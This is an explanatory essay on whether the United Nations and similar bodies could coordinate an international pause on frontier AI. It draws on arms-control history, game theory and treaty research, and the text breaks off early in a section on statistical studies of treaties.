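# Whether the United Nations and similar institutions can coordinate a pause on a transformative technology

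## The claim, and how the United Nations makes rules

Fifty-one states founded the United Nations in 1945 to keep the peace among themselves, and 193 belong to it today. Agencies, treaty organisations and standing conferences have grown up around it. An organisation or conference through which many states act together is called a multilateral body. Governments have repeatedly turned to these bodies to limit technologies that frightened them, including atomic weapons from 1946 and later nerve gas, germ weapons and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

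The latest candidate is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency for "superintelligence", AI far more capable than any human. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

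Some people want more than an agency. They want a pause, meaning an agreed, temporary halt or cap on developing a technology beyond a stated level. People often confuse this with a slowdown, which only reduces the pace. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI among people who all thought it dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. They at least partly agreed that governments would ban new models above a threshold, such as any that took more computing power ("compute") to train than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked only for a slowdown and said that progress would still seem fast. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British peer Lord Hunt, calls for a halt, and Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty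 to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international prohibition. An internationally coordinated slowdown would face many of the same obstacles as a halt, but most people who call the idea unrealistic have a halt in mind.

### The argument

Plenty of people who think a pause would be wise still write it off, because they cannot picture the UN, or anything like it, bringing one about. Laid out in steps, their reasoning is:

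1. A pause works only if nearly every state that could build the technology holds back, and only if each can verify that the others are doing so.
2. Multilateral bodies have rarely secured restraint of that kind.
3. Nothing about AI makes it easier to secure than it was for earlier technologies.
4. So an internationally coordinated pause on AI is unrealistic.

Verification here means the ways parties check on one another, such as inspections, declarations and satellite images. The conclusion is a forecast based on a track record, so a pause could still be possible, and one successful treaty would not refute the forecast. Its strength depends on how bad the record is and whether AI is similar enough to the cases in it for a fair comparison.

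Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that would like a pause to be possible. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked frontier developers to set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause, in case AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage. The matter is urgent because, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably finish on their own has been doubling roughly every four months.

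Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists the obstacles to a pause that Anthropic acknowledged. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs also have ordinary uses. In addition, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. Anthropic's comparison is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. It said that regimes like that one took decades to build, and that AI does not allow that much time. Goldstein also doubts that Beijing would join a pause, an obstacle he thinks Anthropic avoided,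 since the word "China" never appears in its analysis of how to manage the transition.

If some states pause and others refuse, the refusers keep advancing, and the pause itself makes refusing more attractive. Researchers who want to keep working at the frontier move to laboratories abroad. Companies inside the pausing countries rent hardware outside them. Governments that stayed out have a new reason to invest in AI, since their rivals have stopped. Once these outsiders come close to catching up, the states that paused must resume or fall behind. If chips have kept improving in the meantime, AI capabilities may then jump instead of rising gradually, and sudden jumps leave safety researchers the least time to notice and fix mistakes. A sceptic who accepts all this thinks a partial pause is worse than none, because it lets those least concerned about the danger take the lead.

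The hawkish version also denies that universal membership would help. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about and left unpunished, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance with nuclear arms control. If they are right, a treaty that every country signs would still produce only a partial pause, because some signatories would secretly continue. The danger they describe is breakout, a party's secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit.

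AI makes this worse, on their account, because it is such a pure case of dual-use technology, the kind with both civilian and military uses. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector who counts things would find nothing different at noon. (Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section of the article that makes this point, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose. The point stands or falls regardless.)

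They say that computing hours, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and engineering talent are hard to inspect or cap. Yet the policy they prefer, denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, requires tracking much of the same hardware as a pause would. They report that this tracking works badly at present. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks weaken the case for export controls as well as the case for a pause.

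They think Beijing favours AI arms control because China is behind and means to cheat. But China's government has rejected calls to slow the pace because it sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance", the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Suspicious people on each side therefore see a pause as the other side's trick, and they cannot both be right about who would gain. Even Amodei says his slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and it is hard to see Beijing agreeing to that.

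All of these incentives depend on leaders believing that there is a race and that it is worth winning. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject both beliefs in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. But the sceptics' forecast depends more on whether leaders hold these beliefs than on whether the beliefs are true. In September 2026, President Trump wrote, in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins.

### Three replies

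Defenders of a pause can dispute the record, how many states have to agree, or whether the record is a good guide to the future.

Activists mostly begin by citing past agreements. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists several that limited a technology, beginning with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which by its figures covers 197 countries and has cut emissions of those substances by more than 99 per cent since 1986. It also lists the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, with 185 and 193 signatories, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hunt also argues that states have reached agreement on contentious matters before.

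Membership figures are weak evidence, however, because a state gives up nothing when it renounces a weapon it never wanted. PauseAI's list includes a treaty against weather warfare and a non-binding UN declaration on human cloning. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be cases in which states wanted a technology, stopped anyway and let others check that they had stopped. There are fewer of those, and finding out how many requires examining each case.

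Another defence disputes the need for near-universal restraint rather than the record. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union about 5, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The supply chain is even more concentrated. PauseAI points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. If two governments control nine-tenths of the computing capacity, a pause could begin without the signatures of all 193 UN member states.

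PauseAI takes this too far when it says that a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, would be enough to start with because China is far behind. Chinese laboratories now trail by months, and few advocates would defend a one-sided pause. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause although the supporter is proposing a mutual one. The supporter quotes PauseAI, which says that China must sign the treaty too. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai also took Anthropic's June report to imply that both countries would have to take part.

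Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other. Restraint makes sense for each side once it is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that confidence can come from verification and from penalties for a party caught breaking the agreement. The blog post *An easy coordination problem* narrows the group further, to four men who run AI companies, say that AI poses a huge risk, and might simply agree among themselves to stop: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. But Amodei has said that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and an agreement among four Western executives would leave out every Chinese laboratory.

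This defence does not depend on the UN, because a bargain between Washington and Beijing needs no UN vote. A person can accept the defence, agree with the sceptics that the UN could never deliver a pause, and not see that as a problem. Wider bodies matter later. As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, more states become able to reach the frontier, and somebody then has to bring them into the agreement.

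The last reply is that states failed to restrain themselves in the past when they thought the danger was bearable, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought it was grave. Opinion can change. Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing, observed in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that almost nobody in the AI-risk community was demanding strict and immediate regulation before 2022, and that such calls had since become common. He attributed the change mostly to better AI and more public attention, and expected the demands to grow as AI improved.

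That evidence is about activists. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) gathers the most recent signs from governments. In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". In November, he met President Xi Jinping and said that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Four days before Trump spoke, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, had warned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither Trump's remark nor the article called for a slowdown, and some readers may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wrote in September that the sceptics and China were not yet properly scared.

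Nabil observes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the American, Chinese and Russian governments would tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons harms international security. Scholars and officials, however, still dispute whether AI poses an existential risk. Even governments that fear a technology need not restrain it, because the power that makes it frightening can also make them want it. The states that built nuclear weapons did so knowing how dangerous they were.

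Speed is also a problem, since a government that becomes alarmed during a crisis has little time to negotiate. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue proposes drawing up the framework now, with a red line that would trigger the pause and green lines for ending it, and using it after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to change minds. Several groups have already drafted treaty texts. If the supporter is right, states that will not agree now will do so once something frightens them. Nobody can test that in advance, because there has been no past scare of quite this kind.

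### What the UN can and cannot order

Suppose that most governments did want a pause. What they could do through the UN depends on which part of it they used.

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Most decisions need a simple majority, but important ones, including those on peace and security, need two-thirds. Except on internal business such as the budget, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, which a state may ignore however it voted. Nabil gives the example of the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed easily in autumn 2023 but placed no obligation on any state. Five countries, including Russia and India, voted against it, and eight, including China and Israel, abstained.

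Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise force. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting no. The Council will therefore never impose a pause on the United States or China against that country's will, or punish either of them for breaking one. But it could act very fast if the five agreed. In 2004 it required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, without anyone having to negotiate or ratify a treaty. If the United States and China wanted a pause and the other three did not oppose it, the Council could impose it on the remaining states in the same way.

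States usually negotiate arms treaties in specialised conferences, many of which work by consensus, meaning that a decision fails if any participating state objects. The standard example is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members. Governments will not let a majority of other countries decide which weapons they must give up, and having a veto makes them willing to at least take part. But the rule also lets a single state block a treaty. In 1996 India blocked the text of a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the treaty survived only because its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote.

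Technical agencies check compliance. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague inspects chemical plants. Inspectors may go only where a state has agreed by treaty to let them go. If they find cheating, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Nabil doubts that the model suits AI, because reactors and fissile material are physical and under tight government control, while private companies develop most AI from data and algorithms that are much easier to obtain. Advocates of a pause answer that AI chips are physical, and Goldstein agrees that enforcement would have to rely on them.

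A binding agreement, one that states have a legal duty to follow, nearly always takes the form of a treaty, and a treaty has a long life before it does anything:

- Governments negotiate a text and adopt it.
- They sign, which signals an intention to join and obliges them in the meantime not to undermine the treaty's purpose.
- They ratify, usually after a vote at home. In the United States that takes two-thirds of the senators present.
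- The treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified, and it binds only those that have done so.

The test-ban treaty shows how the last step can go wrong. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it was written. A pause on frontier AI could stall in the same way if it had to wait for every state able to build the technology, but if it started without waiting, it would at first cover only some of them.

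States can also leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic measures it, that notice period is three-quarters of the doubling time. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected governments to start with declarations and other non-binding agreements.

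### Four things "coordinate" can mean

People who disagree about whether the UN can coordinate on AI often mean different things by "coordinate". One is bringing states together, including rivals and the many countries that other forums don't invite. Nabil, who opposes a global AI agency, thinks the UN does this better than any other body. Another is establishing shared facts, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI.

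A body can also set norms, which are standards of conduct that states accept without a legal duty or any inspection. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Washington and Beijing set another norm in November 2024, when they reached an understanding, without the UN, that nuclear decisions should not pass to AI. Norms may matter a good deal. Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that rules will not stop the AI race but may keep it from becoming reckless.

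Verified binding restraint is much harder. It means that states accept a legal duty to hold back, others can check that they do, and states that cheat are penalized. The Carnegie Endowment divides AI governance somewhat differently, with a separate category for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, and puts anything resembling a pause under collective security.

The sceptics' claim is about binding, verified restraint, so a well-attended summit or a unanimous declaration does not refute it. But a body that could never impose a pause might still help bring one about, for instance by supplying shared facts that change a government's mind about the danger, or by giving two powers that distrust each other an agreed test for when the red line has been crossed. Each body in the later sections is therefore judged on all four counts.

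## Why states find restraint hard to agree: the theory

States rarely accept binding restraint that others can verify, even when all of them would be better off with it. Scholars of international relations have studied the reasons for decades, and many begin with a simple game. In this example, two states, A and B, can each build a dangerous technology, and each can hold back or race. The scores below are made up. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first.

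| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose state A expects state B to hold back. A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing, because racing gives it the lead. If A expects B to race, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not help, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

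Now suppose both governments come to fear the technology itself. A state that races alone still takes the lead, but it may lose control of what it builds, so the value of racing alone drops from 4 to 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A now prefers to hold back too. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare. Once both states hold back, neither wants to start racing. But mutual racing is just as stable, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

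Each government's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is then worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. Two frightened governments can therefore race, even though both would be better off holding back, if each thinks the other will probably race.

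Fear of the technology makes restraint easier, but fear of losing to a rival makes it harder. If A thought being left behind would be a disaster, and scored it at −3 instead of 0, it would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is about losing to a rival, while the warning in *Qiushi* about human survival concerns the technology.

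A cheap substitute, like fear, can turn the first game into the second. A state that has another way to get most of what it wanted gains less by racing alone.

### Repetition, detection and punishment

States can escape the prisoner's dilemma because they deal with each other year after year. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that cheats by racing first gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 that year, and 1 instead of 3 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, cheating leaves it no better off as long as δ is at least one third, and most governments are that patient.

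Slow detection weakens the threat. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose the cheat collects its 4 every year until the other side notices. Cheating is still a mistake if the other side notices within ten years, but it leaves the cheat better off if noticing takes eleven. The limit is that long because racing alone is worth 4 a year, not much more than the 3 from mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 10, the other side would have to notice within two years to deter cheating.

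All of this assumes that punishment would still hurt a state that cheats. If a secret lead of a few months settled the contest for good, the cheating state would escape punishment, and valuing future benefits would not deter it. That is why people worry much more about breakout with AI than with, say, tariffs.

### Can institutions supply what is missing?

Someone has to detect and punish cheating, and no government stands above the states to do this. In the 1990s, scholars debated in the journal *International Security* whether bodies such as the UN could do it instead. Mearsheimer (1994) argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that they mostly cannot. In his view, states can never be certain of each other's intentions, and nobody will rescue one that guesses wrong, so each wants to be stronger than the others. He argued that the most powerful states write the rules of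 international institutions to keep or increase their own power. He saw NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and thought the underlying balance of power kept Europe stable.

He accepts that rivals cooperate. The superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, he says, because states can make deals that roughly match the distribution of power and satisfy worries about cheating. By that standard, a pause on AI would have to roughly preserve the current balance of power between the United States and China, which would suit Washington better than Beijing.

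His other obstacle is relative gains. A state that worries about the balance of power cares about its rival's score as well as its own. This can remove the incentive for restraint that shared fear creates in the stag hunt. Suppose each state subtracts some fraction of its rival's score from its own. Mutual restraint then gives each state 3 minus that fraction of 3, while racing alone still gives 2, because the rival's score is 0. If the fraction is above one third, racing is better even when the other side holds back. Two governments could therefore agree entirely about the danger and still race because each cared too much about staying ahead.

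Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that Mearsheimer's forecasts had held up poorly. In 1990 he had expected that NATO might fall apart without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would weaken. Five years later both were expanding. They also asked why governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions that made so little difference. Ruggie (1995) added that American leaders after the Second World War had their own institutional aims, as their stance toward the UN showed, and pursued them despite realist opposition.

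Keohane and Martin argue that institutions make agreements easier to reach and promises more credible, and above all that they supply information. A government that knows little about its rival has to plan for the worst, but with more information it can take a chance on restraint. In the stag hunt, this means that p goes up. Institutions also help when states want a deal but disagree about which one. A pause needs an agreed threshold, and both sides might prefer any of several thresholds to no pause, even though each threshold favours one side. A proposal from a body that both accept can give them a threshold to settle on.

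Some theorists argue that relative gains matter less when there are more than two states or when the total gains are large. AI is a mixed case, because the race is nearly between two states, but avoiding a catastrophe would be about as large a gain as any agreement could offer.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Keohane and Martin expect cooperation only where states already have significant interests in common, so neither side thinks the UN could make Washington and Beijing want a pause. They disagree about whether an institution would help once both wanted one. Mearsheimer's own account of the Cold War weakens his position on this point. If the deals made then had to satisfy worries about cheating, the rules and inspections that satisfied those worries helped make the deals possible.

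### Shallow treaties and free riders

Another apparent point in institutions' favour is that states mostly keep their treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes found that compliance was generally good and that punishment had little to do with it. They thought violations came mostly from vague texts, weak administrations and changes that governments could not control, and they recommended advice, money and better ways of settling disputes. If they are right, a pause would need little enforcement, meaning penalties that the other parties impose on a state that breaks the agreement.

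*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly comply with their treaties but disputes the conclusion that enforcement matters little. It describes a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn. Similarly, if states sign only treaties that they find easy to keep, compliance will be high whether or not they would keep harder ones. The compliance record is therefore subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because states choose which treaties to write and join.

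The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that any estimate of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what states would have done. But depth is the right thing to ask about, and membership figures like PauseAI's do not measure it.

They also calculated how much punishment deeper treaties need, using two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. The deepest sustainable cut is about 37 per cent, and it requires a threat of permanent retaliation. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so each further cut requires a threat of longer retaliation. The figures are specific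 to the example, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that the success of small agreements will extend to a large one. A pause on frontier AI would be a very deep agreement, at least for the two leading countries.

Threats also work only if somebody wants to carry them out. Barrett (1994) points out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no third party can enforce an international environmental agreement, and the same is true of a treaty to limit a technology. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member must gain by leaving or cheating. If one does leave or cheat, the others must prefer punishing it to letting the matter drop.

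Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows how hard it becomes to agree on restraint as the number of states grows. To use invented numbers that fit his model, suppose that a state gives up 10 by holding back, and that its restraint is worth 4 to every state, itself included. A state that holds back alone loses 6. If three hold back together, each gives up 10 and gains 12, so it is 2 better off. If one of them leaves, the other two would gain only 8 each, less than the 10 they give up, so they stop too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 2, and because it can foresee this, it stays.

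With ten states in the treaty, each gives up 10 and gets 40, a net gain of 30. If one leaves, the other nine still give up 10 and get 36 each, so they would be worse off if they ended the treaty. They therefore continue, and the state that left gets 36 without giving up anything, which is more than the 30 it gained as a member. Every member can work this out, so the threat to end the treaty if one leaves is not credible.

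Barrett finds that, in general, the more the world stands to gain from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it. For some problems even three countries are too many, and as many as 200 can sustain it only when the total gains are small. The result is much the same if every state keeps the treaties it joins, because states are still free not to join. A treaty is more likely to succeed if it penalises states that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade sanctions. If the countries that make advanced chips backed a pause, they could penalise outsiders in a similar way.

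Barrett's model assumes that all countries are alike, but the countries in the AI race are not. If the United States and China are the only two that matter at first, the threat to resume is credible, since neither would hold back alone for long. Barrett also reasons that a punishment strong enough to stop members from leaving will stop them from cheating. This is true only if the others can see the cheating, which is difficult between two rivals with secret programmes.

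### Why inspection is hard to accept

The usual explanation for arms races is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this explains too little, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let its rival inspect. They ask why states so seldom do this, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016.

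They answer with a model of two states in dispute. A does the monitoring, and B might arm. Each round runs as follows:

1. A either acts against B, by war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection means conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend an amount k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes public at once.
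4. If the attempt fails, A still has a chance τ of finding out that B tried. That chance is higher if B is open.

Without a deal, B arms, because a stronger B gets better offers. A either puts up with this or fights. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have shared, and the amount they would save by avoiding the waste, S, is what pays for a deal. A gives B better terms, and takes them away if it catches B arming. Let G be what B gains from arming successfully, compared with what it gets when A punishes it. B keeps the deal if

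δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. Better monitoring by A increases the left side, so B's promise is believable only above a minimum level of monitoring. That minimum rises as the gain from cheating grows.

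If admitting inspectors did B no other harm, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could let inspectors go everywhere, which would leave A no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. So fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why deals fail.

But inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Past some level of openness, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, so B will not open up that far. An agreement that needs inspection is possible only if the minimum openness that reassures A is below the maximum that is safe for B. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

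The gap between the two levels depends on what the agreement limits. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that many military bases could do and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on making the material is therefore much easier to inspect safely than a ban on making the bomb. The gap also depends on the country, because a state with a free press and civilian-owned factories has fewer secrets for an inspector to stumble on.

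Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had stopped, inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide such work, and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

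Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories and conscripts were harder to observe. France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused them because they would reveal how few weapons it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

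The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, after inspections had come to seem less of a threat to their security. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks it asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Moscow also decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces.

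Iraq is the most persuasive of the three cases, since the government had so little else to hide. But Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That assumes Washington would have settled for disarmament while it was also trying to remove Saddam. They also note that the three races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that they picked important cases but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

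They suggest that a neutral inspectorate could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. This may be the best theoretical argument for giving a UN body a role in a pause, but Iraq shows the risk, because the teams that the CIA penetrated there worked for a UN commission. Better sensors can also help if they let states monitor each other from outside.

### Which technologies are easier to control

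In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how the difficulty of agreeing on restraint varies with the technology. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. They distinguish two variables instead. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about matters unrelated to the agreement.

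They sorted 24 technologies on these two variables. Some moved over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970: few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals that rely on spying or restrict inspectors |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: deals are possible, often with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970: a "dead zone" |

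Among the five technologies in the dead zone they found one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems.

Their best evidence comes from space, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific one from a weapon. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Worsening relations seem a less likely explanation for the failure, because the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in June 1979 the same two governments signed a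 treaty on long-range missiles, which were easy to tell apart from civilian rockets.

It is also hard to isolate one cause in the missile case. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites. In another paper, Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed, with military missiles moving into silos while civilian rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different lessons for AI. One is to build better sensors, and the other is to hope for, or perhaps require, hardware that looks different depending on its use.

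Vaynman and Volpe were pessimistic about agreements to limit AI. They argued that inspectors could not tell military systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings, and that states would refuse this access because their armies and industries would use the same methods throughout. They recommended rules on how states use AI rather than limits, such as a pause, on what states can build.

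But Coe and Vaynman's forecast concerns agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. A pause would stop both above a certain level, so an inspector would not have to tell them apart. They mention a similar solution in a footnote about the 1930s, when the powers could in principle have made mechanised armies easy to monitor by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody would have agreed to give up civilian vehicles for this. An AI pause would mean losing the civilian value of the models that nobody builds while it lasts, which is large but might be bearable for a while. Integration remains a problem, because the data centres that train frontier models also hold many other secrets.

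### When rivals become less sure of each other

The prospects for an agreement sometimes change faster than technology and power alone would explain. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that rival states are more likely to make arms control agreements when politics inside one of the countries becomes unsettled, for instance through a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. She counts about 225 arms control agreements between rivals since 1713.

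Uncertainty about a rival can make an agreement more likely. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If upheaval in the rival state lowers that to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided that it comes with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, "hedging", states that used to trust an informal understanding become less sure of it and write it down, with light monitoring.

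The stag hunt shows why monitoring matters. In that game, each state needed at least an even chance that the other would hold back. Suppose monitoring lets a state notice cheating early and recover some of its losses, so that holding back alone scores 0.5 instead of 0. The chance it needs then falls from one half to one third.

Her example is again the 1987 treaty. Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's were trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and lost midterm elections meant for Reagan. Neither side trusted the other, but they signed within months. Vaynman's earlier dissertation (2014), also called *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the idea more broadly, using agreements from 1816 to 2007. She found that political volatility made an agreement more likely even after controlling for other causes.

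This argument holds that upheavals help agreements begin, but they can also end them. Political change in Germany and Japan led both to abandon the interwar naval treaties. Advocates of an AI pause also cannot choose when an opening for agreement will come or know how long it will last, which is another reason to have a treaty text ready beforehand.

### Conditions for success

Taken together, these theories imply that a pause on a technology has its best chance when:

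- Few states are essential to it, so that each knows the restraint would end if it left.
- Those states fear the technology more than they fear losing to each other, and each believes this of the others.
- They have affordable substitutes for what they give up.
- Monitoring reveals cheating early enough for a response, and reveals little else.
- Penalties cost the cheat more than it gains, and cost the states that impose them little enough that they would go through with it.

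## Statistical studies of whether treaties and the UN work

Researchers have also tested treaties statistically, by comparing many countries over many years to see whether those that joined a treaty behaved differently from those that did not. The broadest attempt is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), for which Hoffman, Baral and colleagues spent about ten years gathering every such study they could find. They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, Hoffman recalls in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept the 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries, and averaged the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

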